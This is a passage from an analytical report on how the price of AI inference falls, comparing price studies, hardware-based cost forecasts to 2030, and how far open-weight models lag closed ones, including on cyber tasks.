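| AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7 (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7 (1.9 to 11.3) | 7.0 | 2.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7 (0.7 to 32) | too few models | 1.6 | too few models |

The headline rate of 5- to 10-fold a year summarizes the first column. The software figure is based on 13 price points and is consistent with no change in prices.

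The MIT team gives three reasons for finding slower declines than Epoch AI: it counted tokens, studied a later period, and had nearly ten times as many models per test. The second reason is doubtful. The team suggests that prices fell unusually fast in the market's first years, but Epoch AI's median decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year when it excluded data from before January 2024. Counting tokens matters mainly because it lets the team include reasoning models. When Epoch AI compared token prices with the full cost of running a test for non-reasoning models, the largest gap it found was between declines of 400-fold and 200-fold.

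Epoch AI's choice of starting point probably also contributes. Each of its lines starts when a new model sets a record, which is when that score is most expensive. A regression across all scores gives less weight to those first steep drops.

### Separating algorithms, hardware and competition

*The Price of Progress* splits the price decline into shrinking margins, better hardware and algorithmic progress. Anyone can host an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The MIT team therefore attributes the decline for open-weight models to technical progress, and any faster decline among other models to shrinking margins. It then divides the open-weight rate by the yearly improvement in hardware and calls the remaining factor, about 3-fold a year, algorithmic progress, which broadly includes better training data and training small models on the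 output of large ones.

The table below applies these steps to the figures for all models and for open-weight models. The percentages are shares of the decline, measured in logs.

| Factor | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 3.2 (70%) | 3.3 (48%) |
| Hardware | 1.43 (21%) | 1.43 (15%) |
| Competition | 1.15 (9%) | 2.5 (37%) |
| Total yearly reduction | 5.3 | 11.7 |

The competition row is the least certain because the intervals for open-weight models and for all models overlap almost completely on GPQA Diamond and substantially on AIME.

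The split also assumes that margins on open-weight models stayed the same. Those margins needn't be zero, and Patel and colleagues' estimates for DeepSeek R1 on Crusoe suggest they weren't. If margins shrank during the period, competition explains some of the 3-fold change. A commenter on Gundlach and colleagues' post also objected that even the cheapest host may charge for fast responses. Gundlach and colleagues agreed that many hosts do, and hoped that taking the lowest price for every model would limit the problem.

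The gap between open-weight models and the best closed ones also has to stay about the same. Epoch AI estimates that it has averaged four months since January 2026, while *The Price of Progress* assumes a few months to a year. A narrowing gap would make open-weight prices fall faster than the underlying technology improved.

The filter matters more than either of these. Without it, the open-weight price of a given GPQA score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and after dividing out hardware improvements, it rose slightly. The MIT team explains that many developers build models for other purposes, such as speed, so a low score on one test doesn't mean slow progress. That is reasonable, but the filter also removes the models that would flatten the trend. The 3-fold rate therefore describes the best new models on a given test, and typical new models improved more slowly.

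Hardware is the factor most relevant to a chip-based forecast, and the team's figure for it is probably too low. Epoch AI found that computing power per dollar improves by 30 percent a year, a factor of 1.30, but the team read this as costs falling 30 percent a year, a factor of 1.43. That error changes little. A larger problem is that peak computing power understates how much newer chips cut the cost of tokens. The next table divides the open-weight rate on GPQA, 4.6, by other estimates of the yearly hardware gain.

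| Estimate of the yearly hardware gain | Factor | What remains for algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Peak computing power per dollar, up 30% | 1.30 | 3.5 |
| Value that the MIT team used | 1.43 | 3.2 |
| Epoch AI's series weighted by spending, up 49% | 1.49 | 3.1 |
| 8-bit computing power per dollar, up 40%, with 1.8 times as much inference per unit | 2.48 | 1.9 |
| H100 to GB300, DeepSeek R1 at 40 tokens a second | 3.33 | 1.4 |

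The last row is an upper limit for this period because most models still ran on older chips. The row above it combines figures from different years. Even so, hardware could account for well over half of the open-weight decline or less than a fifth, depending on whether the analyst measures chips by peak speed or by the tokens they produce.

Gundlach and colleagues' post avoids the division by comparing old and new models at mid-2025 prices, so every model ran on roughly the same hardware. A regression on open-weight models gave a decline of 3- to 4-fold a year in the models' own cost, and tracking the cheapest models in each score band gave about 12-fold. The regression result agrees with the paper's 3-fold figure. Gundlach and colleagues also found that input prices fell almost twice as fast as output prices, so savings are smaller for reasoning models and agents that write a lot.

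### High scores get cheaper faster

The MIT team also tracked the price of the cheapest model in each score band. On GPQA Diamond, that price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band but only 1.7-fold in the lowest. In the 40 to 60 percent band, closed models had a sudden price drop that open models did not, which the team attributes to competition.

The team suggests that developers of strong models make more use of efficient designs such as mixture of experts and of training small models on large ones. The gap may also reflect how recently each score became possible. A score is expensive when only the newest model reaches it, and its price falls as cheaper models catch up. In the lowest band, tiny models are already good enough, so there is little room to shrink them further. Taking 1.43 as the hardware gain, chips explain about two thirds of the 1.7-fold decline in the lowest band and a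 tenth of the decline in the highest. A forecast based on chips should therefore work best for simple tasks that small models have handled for years.

Du found the reverse pattern, with prices falling fastest for cheap models and hardly at all for flagships. The two results are compatible because Du tracks what a company charges for a model in a given price range, while the MIT team tracks the price of reaching a given score. The best model costs about the same every year, but a cheap model soon matches the previous year's best score.

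### What 2026 data add

In September 2026, Epoch AI published a new estimate that the price was falling 13-fold a year. According to Zhu, the estimate measures the cost of completing tasks since 2023 across models, reasoning settings and token budgets, which answers the main objection to the 2025 study.

Zhu's own index shows a much slower decline. He estimated each model's capability from its scores on up to 64 tests, then used a regression to find how posted prices changed from month to month at a fixed capability. Between January 2025 and July 2026, these prices fell about 40 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent. The average price of the models on sale rose slightly, so the whole decline came from better models arriving at similar prices. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, mainly because of DeepSeek-R1 and two small versions of GPT-5. The index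 did not fall from January to July 2026.

| Series | Period | What it follows | Yearly reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | 2021 to early 2025 | Lowest token price at a given score | 9 to 900 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | April 2024 to November 2025 | Price of running a test at a given score | 5 to 10 times |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | since 2023 | Cost of completing tasks | 13 times |
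| OECD index, as Zhu reports it | March 2023 to January 2025 | Average price, adjusted for quality | 2.4 times |
| Zhu's index | January 2025 to July 2026 | Average list price at a given capability | 1.7 times |
| Zhu, models already on sale | January 2025 to July 2026 | The same model's list price | 1.07 times |

The rates differ mostly because each describes a different buyer. A buyer who keeps the same model saves about 7 percent a year, while one who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job saves far more. Zhu's index counts every listed model equally, even those few people use. For 56 models with usage data in 2025, weighting by tokens used steepened the price decline from about 7-fold to about 21-fold a year. Both estimates have wide uncertainty intervals and come from a single marketplace.

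The early 2026 pause in price declines may already be over. OpenAI cut Luna's price on 30 July, at the end of the period Zhu studied. Adding August raises his estimated rate of decline from 0.51 to 0.73 a year in logs, but he distrusts that month because his August prices came from a different source. Of the 203 models he could price in both July and August, 72 percent kept the same price.

All of these series except the last depend on tests that may have leaked into training data. A cheap new model that has seen the questions scores too high, which makes the price of a given level of capability seem to fall. Zhu checked nine of the tests that anchor his scale and found signs of leakage in six. Removing those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but with one standard correction for measurement error it cut the yearly price decline from 0.75 to 0.35 in logs.

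A figure in Wing VC's essay suggests that prices for older capabilities are now falling more slowly. According to the essay, output at GPT-4's level is about 300 times cheaper than in March 2023. In Epoch AI's table, the price of matching GPT-4's score on GPQA had already fallen 312-fold by December 2024. If the essay's figure is current, the price of that level of output has hardly fallen since then, but the essay may be repeating an older estimate.

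### Why a task can cost more while tokens get cheaper

The price of a task is the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the price per token. *The Price of Progress* finds that the cost of running the best available model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the price of achieving any given score fell. That range is based on only five to seven record-setting models per test, but the direction is clear. The MIT paper cites OpenAI's o3, which at its highest setting used about $3,000 of computing per task on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

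Longer reasoning and larger models both raise the price of a task. On GPQA Diamond, the yearly improvement among the best-value models drops by about half when the regression holds the price of running the test fixed, which means that much of the apparent progress came with higher spending. On the mathematics test, it drops by only about 15 percent, and a model with a budget of $0.10 took roughly three months to match a $1.00 model.

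Agents, which work in many steps and call tools, add a third cause because the model rereads the whole session record at each step. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files and takes 50 steps, each adding 2,000 tokens to the record, of which the model writes 500. It reads 2.95 million tokens in total and writes 25,000. Providers charge about a tenth of the input price for text the system has already processed, which here is all but 108,000 of the tokens read. The table uses the list prices that Woolf gives.

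| Task | Tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol | Luna, June 2026 | Luna after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question (1,000 tokens in, 500 out) | 1,500 | $0.020 | $0.004 | $0.0008 |
| Agent session | 2.98 million | $2.71 | $0.54 | $0.11 |

On Sol, the agent session costs about 135 times as much as the question. A customer who switches from asking Sol questions to running an agent on Luna pays about five times as much per task, even after the 80 percent cut.

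The average price per token, however, is lower for the agent session. It costs $0.91 per million tokens on Sol, compared with about $13 for the question, because nearly all of the session's tokens are reread at a low price. Firms that shift from questions to agents therefore pay less per token even if list prices stay the same. Ramp's 41 percent fall in the effective price may partly reflect this shift, along with moves to smaller models. Ramp's lead economist told Phillips that businesses can now get a lot done with fairly cheap models, and that the heaviest users are slowing their spending the most.

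Token prices can also rise while the cost of a task falls. Epoch AI compares two models that each solved about 27 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million and cost about a third as much in total. Each GPT-5.2 token therefore cost nearly three times as much, so a token price index would have shown an increase.

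Researchers disagree about how long a new capability stays expensive. In Epoch AI's account, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that current training methods mainly teach models to make good use of longer outputs. This raises the cost of each use, which, unlike the cost of training, can't be spread over more customers. Epoch AI replies that he looked only at models that were the best available at release, and that the cost of any given ability falls quickly afterwards. It concedes that very small models may never manage complex agent work, and that models trained on a larger model's output tend to be more brittle than their test scores suggest.

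The cost of a fixed task falls fast, but the cost of the hardest task AI can do keeps rising because people move on to harder tasks. Measuring the second trend takes care. Ord points out that METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, sometimes spent just enough for a model to reach its best performance and sometimes many times more. Its total spending therefore can't be used as the price of that performance.

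## Testing the forecasts against token costs

The price studies' estimates of the yearly fall in AI prices range from 1.07-fold to 900-fold, depending on what they count, so a forecast based on chips can match one estimate and badly miss another. The test below runs from the end of 2023, when the H100 was the main AI chip, to the end of 2025, when Blackwell chips took most new spending.

### Three forecasts and a baseline

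Each hardware record gives one yearly rate. Energy per terahash in bitcoin mining fell 26 percent a year between the S9 (2016) and the S19 Pro (2020). Computing power per dollar rose 33 percent a year for GPUs released from 2006 to 2021. Epoch AI's spending-weighted series for AI accelerators grew 49 percent a year.

The accelerator rate has an unfair advantage because it comes from 2023 to 2025, the same years the forecast covers. At the end of 2023 an analyst would have had only four quarters of that series, in which performance per dollar fell from 0.92 to 0.89 on the H100 scale, suggesting no progress. The test still uses the accelerator rate of 49 percent, to show how well a chip trend could have predicted costs with perfect information about chips.

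If everything else in the cost formula stays the same, the cost per token falls by the same factor as computing power per dollar rises. At 49 percent growth a year, computing power per dollar rises by a factor of 1.49² = 2.22 in two years, so tokens that cost $1.00 at the end of 2023 should cost $0.45 at the end of 2025. The baseline forecast is that they still cost $1.00.

The error bands use the wider version of the random-walk formula, which carries 63 percent of each year's shock into the next. The noise is 0.24, Lafond and colleagues' estimate for transistors. The records cover about four years for mining, 15 for GPUs and three for accelerators. For accelerators, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.51 in logs, and a 95 percent band of a factor of 2.7 either way.

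| Forecast | Yearly fall in cost | Fall by the end of 2025 | 95 percent band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining chips | 26% | 1.8× | 0.7× to 4.8× |
| GPUs, 2006–2021 | 25% | 1.8× | 0.8× to 4.1× |
| AI accelerators | 33% | 2.2× | 0.8× to 6.0× |
| No change | 0% | 1.0× | 0.4× to 2.2× |

A value below 1 means that costs rise.

### Three kinds of outcome

The test takes the cost of running one model from SemiAnalysis' measurements with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. Each comparison uses the speed closest to half the maximum, for the reasons given earlier. At 58 tokens a second per user, Llama 3.3 70B cost $0.277 per million tokens on the H100 and $0.095 on the B200. At 54 tokens a second, DeepSeek R1 cost $0.59 on the H100 and $0.082 on a GB200 rack.

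The other outcomes are prices from the regressions in *The Price of Progress*. One is the price of open-weight models at a given GPQA Diamond score, both for all models and for only the best-value ones. The other is the price of a fixed capability across open and closed models. The study ran from April 2024 to November 2025, and the test assumes that its yearly rates held for the full two years.

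The log error is the logarithm of the actual fall minus the logarithm of the forecast fall. For Llama and the mining rate it is 1.07 − 0.61 = 0.46, so the actual cost was 63 percent of the forecast. An error of 0.69 means the forecast cost was off by a factor of two. A negative error means costs fell less than forecast. "In" and "out" show whether the outcome lies inside the 95 percent band.

| Outcome | Actual fall | Mining chips | GPUs | AI accelerators | No change |
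|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, cost on newer chips | 2.9× | 0.46, in | 0.50, in | 0.27, in | 1.07, out |
| DeepSeek R1, cost on newer chips | 7.2× | 1.36, out | 1.40, out | 1.18, out | 1.97, out |
| Open-weight models, all | 1.5× | −0.23, in | −0.18, in | −0.41, in | 0.39, in |
| Open-weight models, best value | 21× | 2.44, out | 2.48, out | 2.26, out | 3.05, out |
| Fixed capability, science test | 28× | 2.73, out | 2.77, out | 2.54, out | 3.34, out |
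| Fixed capability, mathematics test | 136× | 4.30, out | 4.34, out | 4.12, out | 4.91, out |

The choice of hardware record makes little difference to a two-year forecast. The three forecasts range only from 1.8 to 2.2, while the outcomes range from 1.5 to 136.

Llama's cost was within all three chip forecast bands when measured from the H100. Measured from the H200, the cost in SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · Performance per Dollar* fell only 1.5- to 1.7-fold, and all three chip forecasts are too optimistic.

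People who rent chips may have seen no fall in token costs. In the Artificial Analysis tests reported by Diakov, NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell systems all cost between $1.06 and $1.45 per million tokens at rental prices, and the H100 was the cheapest. Those tests ran Llama 3.3 70B at 30 tokens a second, a speed the older H100 handles easily. The no-change forecast would have been the most accurate for these tests.

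DeepSeek R1 fell outside every band because the rack, which links 72 chips, brought a large one-time gain for big mixture-of-experts models. The noise value for memory chips, 0.38, is arguably a better fit for hardware whose speed depends so much on memory. With that value, the accelerator band widens to a factor of 4.8, and both it and the mining band include the outcome. The GPU forecast still narrowly misses it.

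Both cost comparisons use current software and July 2026 hourly costs for every chip, so they leave out the gains operators got from software improvements. Wccftech reports that between two successive rounds of the MLPerf benchmark, the GB300's output on DeepSeek R1 rose 2.8-fold in the test with a response-time limit and 1.7-fold without one, while its output on Llama 3.1 405B without a limit rose 1.2-fold. These gains may already be running out. In the following round, NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists a 288-chip GB300 system whose output per chip on DeepSeek R1 fell from about 8,100 to 7,000 tokens a second with the limit and from about 9,800 to 9,400 without it.

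The good score for open-weight models as a whole only weakly supports the chip forecasts. Prices fell an estimated 1.2-fold a year, but the 90 percent interval runs from 0.6 to 2.4, so they may have risen. On the mathematics test, prices for the same group of models fell 2.7-fold a year, or about 7-fold over two years, which is outside every forecast band.

A customer who always bought DeepSeek's leading model would have paid more each time. By Du's figures, the company charged $0.14 per million input tokens for V2 in May 2024 and $0.55 for R1 in early 2025. V4 Pro's official peak price was $1.32 in September 2026, according to *Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026). The price rose ninefold over a period in which the GPU trend predicted it would halve, though each model was more capable than the last.

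The forecast prices for a fixed capability were about 13 to 77 times too high. No plausible error band for a chip trend would include the actual prices, because most of the price drop comes from smaller models matching the capability of larger ones.

### The share of the decline that hardware explains

Shares of the decline, measured in logs as before, show how large the missing part is. If the price of a fixed capability falls 5-fold a year, a hardware gain of 49 percent accounts for

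log(1.49) ÷ log(5) = 0.40 ÷ 1.61 = 25 percent

of the decline. If the price falls 10-fold, the share is 0.40 ÷ 2.30 = 17 percent. The next table repeats the calculation for other measures of hardware.

| Measure of hardware progress | Yearly factor | Share of a 5-fold fall | Share of a 10-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, 2006–2021 | 1.33 | 18% | 12% |
| AI accelerators, weighted by spending | 1.49 | 25% | 17% |
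| Llama 3.3 70B, measured token cost | 1.71 | 33% | 23% |
| DeepSeek R1, measured token cost | 2.68 | 61% | 43% |

The DeepSeek row is close to an upper limit because it assumes that every token moved from the H100 to a GB200 rack within two years.

A forecaster could add a second rate for better algorithms. *The Price of Progress* estimates this rate at about 3-fold a year, by dividing the 4.6-fold decline observed for the best-value open-weight models by a hardware rate. Because the estimate is derived from that decline, the forecast isn't tested by the fact that 3 × 1.49 is about 4.5, close to the observed figure. A valid test would need a pre-2024 estimate of algorithmic progress. The hindcast could then show whether the two rates together predict token costs better than the chip trend alone.

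### Two forecasts of a tenfold fall each year

The best-known forecasts extrapolate from past token prices rather than from chips. In November 2024, Appenzeller proposed that the cost of using a model of equal performance falls tenfold every year. He based this on the thousandfold drop for a score of 42 on MMLU. For a score of 83, which no model had reached before GPT-4, the price had fallen 62-fold in about 20 months, or roughly 12-fold a year. He expected the decline to continue but warned that it might slow, since some of its causes, such as lower-precision arithmetic, might not keep reducing costs.

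For the easier score, 42, the price decline slowed almost immediately. The cheapest model with that score cost $0.06 per million tokens when Appenzeller wrote. A tenfold yearly fall would have cut that to about $0.0025 by the end of March 2026. Du collected prices for 318 models from OpenRouter at that time, and the cheapest cost $0.01. Even if that model matched the score, the price fell by at most a factor of 3.7 a year.

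Progress also stopped in Du's analysis of price against quality, where the best ratio of quality to price improved about fourfold during 2024 and then did not change from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. This is weak evidence about strong models, because under Du's method a model that costs twice as much must score twice as high to count as equally efficient. Only two of the 318 models met that standard, both priced at $0.01. The plateau reflects the price of the very cheapest models, which may be near a floor set by the cost of running any model at all.

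The forecast of a 10-fold yearly decline has held up much better for harder scores. Costs fell 5.3-fold and 11.7-fold a year on the science and mathematics tests, and Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate is 13-fold. However, an error in the yearly rate compounds. Over two years, a 10-fold yearly decline produces a 100-fold fall, while a 5.3-fold yearly decline produces a 28-fold fall.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same forecast in February 2025, writing that the cost of using "a given level of AI" falls about tenfold every 12 months (quoted in Willison, 2025). As evidence he cited a 150-fold drop in the price per token between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. Du's list prices for those two models are $30 and $5 per million input tokens, a sixfold drop, or 4.6-fold a year. Altman's figure is closer to the 200-fold difference between GPT-4 and the much smaller GPT-4o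 mini, which cost $0.15. A 150-fold drop over 14 months would be more than 70-fold a year, so neither drop supports a rate of tenfold a year.

GPT-4o was better than GPT-4, so the price of GPT-4-level capability fell by more than sixfold, and Altman's rate may still be about right for that price. Since February 2025, the rate can only have been about right for buyers who always switch to the cheapest model that can do the job. Average list prices at a given capability fell far more slowly, and the price of a model already in use hardly changed on average.

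### Gartner's forecast for a trillion-parameter model

Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, forecast providers' costs rather than the prices customers pay. It expects that running a language model with a trillion parameters will cost providers over 90 percent less in 2030 than in 2025. A 90 percent fall over five years is equivalent to a fall of 37 percent, or a factor of 1.58, each year. The forecast holds the model's size constant but not its ability, so a trillion-parameter model in 2030 could be much more capable than one in 2025.

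Gartner's rate is close to the accelerator trend of 33 percent a year, but its causes include model design, higher utilization, and running some work on users' own devices, as well as chips specialized for inference. Gartner also expects models in 2030 to be up to 100 times more cost-efficient than the first ones of similar size in 2022. Together, the two figures imply a tenfold gain from 2022 to 2025, with costs falling about 54 percent a year, followed by slower progress.

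Gartner modelled one group of scenarios with the most advanced chips and another with a mix of available chips, where costs are considerably higher. The firm does not expect providers to pass on all the savings. It also estimates that agents use 5 to 30 times more tokens per task than a standard chatbot.

It is too early to score a forecast for 2030, but measurements of Rubin give a first indication. *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72?* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026) analyses results that the cloud company CoreWeave obtained with DeepSeek R1 on a pre-production Rubin rack. It divides each system's full hourly cost, $3.57 per GPU for Rubin and $1.84 for the GB200, by its output. The next table shows how many times cheaper Rubin's output tokens were.

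| Tokens a second per user | Compared with the GB200 on 2025 software | Compared with the GB200 on July 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| Low speeds | just over 2 | about 1.5 |
| 200 | 5 | 3 |

Dividing the two columns isolates the effect of software, which cut the GB200's cost by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 1.7 in about a year. That is as much as Gartner expects from all causes together. If Rubin is included, costs on the newest hardware are falling faster than Gartner's rate. The average operator still runs many older chips, so its costs are probably falling at closer to Gartner's rate.

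A newer chip does not always lower the cost per token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* covers an open-weight model of the size Gartner chose. At 141 tokens a second per user, the model cost $0.70 per million tokens on the GB200 and $0.83 on the newer GB300. At Gartner's rate of decline, $0.70 in mid-2026 would fall to about $0.11 by mid-2030.

### A forecast to 2030

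The forecast below is for the cost of running DeepSeek R1 with 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, at 54 tokens a second per user. It covers the four years from the end of 2026 and assumes the operator owns the newest chip on sale in volume.

The starting point is about $0.055 per million tokens, which is the GB200's $0.082 divided by Rubin's advantage of 1.5 at speeds up to 100 tokens a second. It is approximate because the 1.5 comes from a comparison at 4-bit precision, while the $0.082 is an 8-bit cost.

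NVIDIA's MLPerf results, which are a preview in Rubin's case, can be used to check the forecasts. Dividing SemiAnalysis' hourly costs of $1.86, $2.31 and $3.61 by the output per chip gives the following costs per million tokens on DeepSeek R1.

| Slowest speed allowed per user | GB200 | GB300 | Rubin | GB200 ÷ Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $0.071 | $0.068 | $0.061 | 1.2 |
| 12.5 tokens a second | $0.093 | $0.091 | $0.061 | 1.5 |
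| 67 tokens a second | $0.155 | $0.178 | $0.111 | 1.4 |

Rubin's advantage over Blackwell is again about 1.5 times when users need a reasonable speed. It will probably grow, because engineers have had much less time to tune software for Rubin. Pulse 2.0 reports NVIDIA's claim of up to 35 times lower cost than the GB300, but that claim is for a different model running coding sessions, and no measurement on DeepSeek R1 shows a reduction near that size.

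The forecast also needs a yearly rate of decline. From the H100 to Rubin, the cost of running DeepSeek R1 fell about 11-fold (7.2 × 1.5) in three years, or 55 percent a year. Extending that rate would repeat the mistake of the mining forecast, which treated a one-time catch-up as a continuing trend. Most of the gain came with the move to 72-chip racks, and Rubin uses racks of the same size. The accelerator rate of 33 percent a year is more cautious. In logs, it is a drift of −0.40 a year, between about −0.2 from the GB200 to Rubin and about −1.0 from the H100 to the GB200.

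The central forecast for the end of 2030 is

$0.055 × e^(−0.40 × 4) ≈ $0.011 per million tokens

This is a fivefold fall in four years, about as much as the price of a fixed capability falls in one.

With noise of 0.24 and three years of history, the simple error formula gives a variance of 0.0576 × (4 + 16/3) = 0.54. Assuming that part of each shock carries into the next year raises the variance to 0.81, which gives a standard deviation of 0.90, or a factor of 2.5. The cost should land between $0.0045 and $0.027 about two thirds of the time. The 95 percent band runs from $0.002 to $0.065. Its upper end is above today's cost, so three years of data can't rule out that costs will stop falling.

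| Basis | Yearly fall | Cost at the end of 2030 | Two-thirds range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs, 2006–2021 | 25% | $0.017 | $0.009 to $0.035 |
| AI accelerators | 33% | $0.011 | $0.0045 to $0.027 |
| Gartner's rate | 37% | $0.009 | none published |
| DeepSeek R1 since the end of 2023 | 55% | $0.0023 | $0.0009 to $0.0056 |

The forecast from the GPU record has a narrower range because the record covers 15 years instead of three, so its drift is more certain. A forecaster who distrusts the 2023 to 2025 boom could reasonably prefer the GPU record.

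Only Gartner's rate covers more than hardware, so the other three rows leave out gains from better software. A further doubling of output from software by 2030 would lower the central forecast to about $0.0055, still inside the two-thirds range. Software also makes the starting cost uncertain. In SemiAnalysis' autumn 2026 results, the cost of running one model on the GB200 fell 81 percent in at most two months, while another model became 7 percent more expensive to run on AMD's MI355X. The average token will cost more than the forecast, because operators keep older chips in service for years.

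**A new type of chip** would lower the bottom of the forecast range. If one halved the cost of every token once and progress then continued at the old rate, the central forecast would again be about $0.0055. A chip that costs less per hour can reduce the cost per token even if it is slower than Rubin. At SemiAnalysis' hourly costs, OpenAI's Jalapeño ($1.47) matches Rubin's cost per token if it produces 41 percent as many tokens per hour, and Google's TPU v7 ($1.03) does so at 29 percent. Jalapeño is for OpenAI's own use, so other operators would benefit only through prices.

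**A memory shortage** would instead raise the hourly cost. Its effect on one generation could be modest. In the earlier estimate for Rubin, costlier memory removed about a seventh of the gain per GPU. The larger problem is that shortages come and go unpredictably. Replacing the noise for transistors with the noise for memory chips raises the one-standard-deviation factor from 2.5 to 4.1 and widens the two-thirds range to $0.003 to $0.046. The 95 percent band then spans a factor of 16 either way, which is too wide for planning.

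**The end of precision gains** would slow the growth in computing power per dollar. Rubin can already store a model's parameters in about 3 bits each, by keeping a 3-bit index for every parameter and looking up its value in a small table shared by 512 parameters. For Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, Ibarra and colleagues calculate that this cuts the memory needed for the parameters from about 1,490 to 1,090 gigabytes. That saves about a quarter, whereas each earlier halving of precision saved half, and the arithmetic still runs at 8 bits. Rubin can also skip half of the intermediate results in some calculations, but NVIDIA has not published the effect on accuracy. Leaving out Blackwell Ultra's 4-bit advantage lowers the growth in computing power per dollar from 49 to 40 percent a year. At that rate, the cost in 2030 would be $0.014. At 30 percent, close to the long-run rate for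 32-bit arithmetic, it would be $0.019.

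## Who gains access when costs fall

If the cost of running DeepSeek R1 falls fivefold by 2030, a student and a large AI company will both pay less for the same tokens, but they will probably use the saving differently. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper computing. Each year, more people can afford a given capability (the access effect), and any given budget, including the largest, buys more capability (the performance effect). The paper is about the cost of training models, but both effects also apply to the cost of running them.

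In their model, performance depends on the money invested:

performance = algorithmic efficiency(hardware price-performance(investment))

Better chips perform more operations per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from those operations. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, an average fall of nearly fourfold a year.

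### How long a capability stays out of reach

Suppose a task costs $1,000 in tokens today and the cost falls threefold a year. A large company pays the $1,000 now. A small firm that can spend $100 has to wait 2.1 years, and an individual who can spend $10 has to wait 4.2 years. By then the company's $1,000 buys 100 times as much of the same work, and the company has probably moved on to tasks that were not available at any price at the start.

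The waiting time is

years = log(cost today ÷ budget) ÷ log(yearly reduction factor)

| Yearly reduction | Where a rate like this appears | Years until $100 | Years until $10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | Computing power per dollar of AI accelerators | 5.7 | 11.4 |
| 3× | Algorithmic progress alone | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 5× | Price of a fixed capability, low estimate | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| 10× | Price of a fixed capability, high estimate | 1.0 | 2.0 |

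A forecast that counts only better chips puts the $10 task more than eleven years away. Counting better and smaller models as well shortens the wait to two or three years. A customer who stays with one model whose list price falls 7 percent a year would wait more than 60 years. The two-to-three-year forecast also depends on prices continuing to fall steeply, but nearly all of the drop in the price of GPT-4-level performance on science questions happened in 14 months.

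The same formula gives the lead that a larger budget buys. A hundredfold larger budget buys a lead of 4.2 years if costs fall threefold a year, but only 2 years if they fall tenfold. The lead lengthens if the larger budget grows faster than the smaller one. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the largest developers doubled their spending on training every two years. If the company's budget grew at that pace for five years while the individual's stayed at $10, the lead would grow from 4.2 years to 5.8.

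The lead shrinks on tasks where extra capability has no use. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so money spent on better digit readers since then has bought almost nothing, and latecomers have caught up. Something similar may be happening with short office and coding tasks. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) concludes that both open and closed models can do jobs that take a person less than eight hours, and that closed models lead on jobs of eight to twelve hours. But in trading or litigation, the advantage comes from being better than the opponent, so even a small lead can stay valuable.

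### How far open-weight models trail

When developers publish a model's weights, others can use it without paying to train it, so capabilities spread much faster than differences in budget suggest. For each major open-weight release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an Artificial Analysis index built for comparisons over time.

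| Open-weight model | Developer | Lag on the day its weights came out |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 days |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 days |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 days |

An open model's lag behind closed models is shortest on its release day and grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown from 64 to 93 days by 3 December 2026, when it scored 337 and the closed leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The lag behind the labs' internal models is probably longer, since Raschka could count only models sold to the public.

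Other general measures of how far open models lag behind closed ones give similar figures. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an average lag of four months for 2026, slightly longer than the three months Epoch AI reported in October 2025. In Mozilla's analysis of METR's data on task length, the best closed model handled tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one, and task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months. This implies a lag of log₂(1.74) × 5.5, or about 4.4 months.

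Open models lag further behind on tests that developers can't see in advance. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, estimates the lag at 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones, probably because developers tune their models on public tests or the questions leak into training data. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, such as building data tools. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that no model could do them reliably, and that open-weight models struggled even with well-defined tasks. Four months is therefore probably too short an estimate of the lag in practical work.

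Several groups have also measured how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability, which matters most for misuse. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares scores on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 in October 2026, between OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Some of the scores come from only a few tests.

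In the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own tests, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it on 70 short hacking tasks, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

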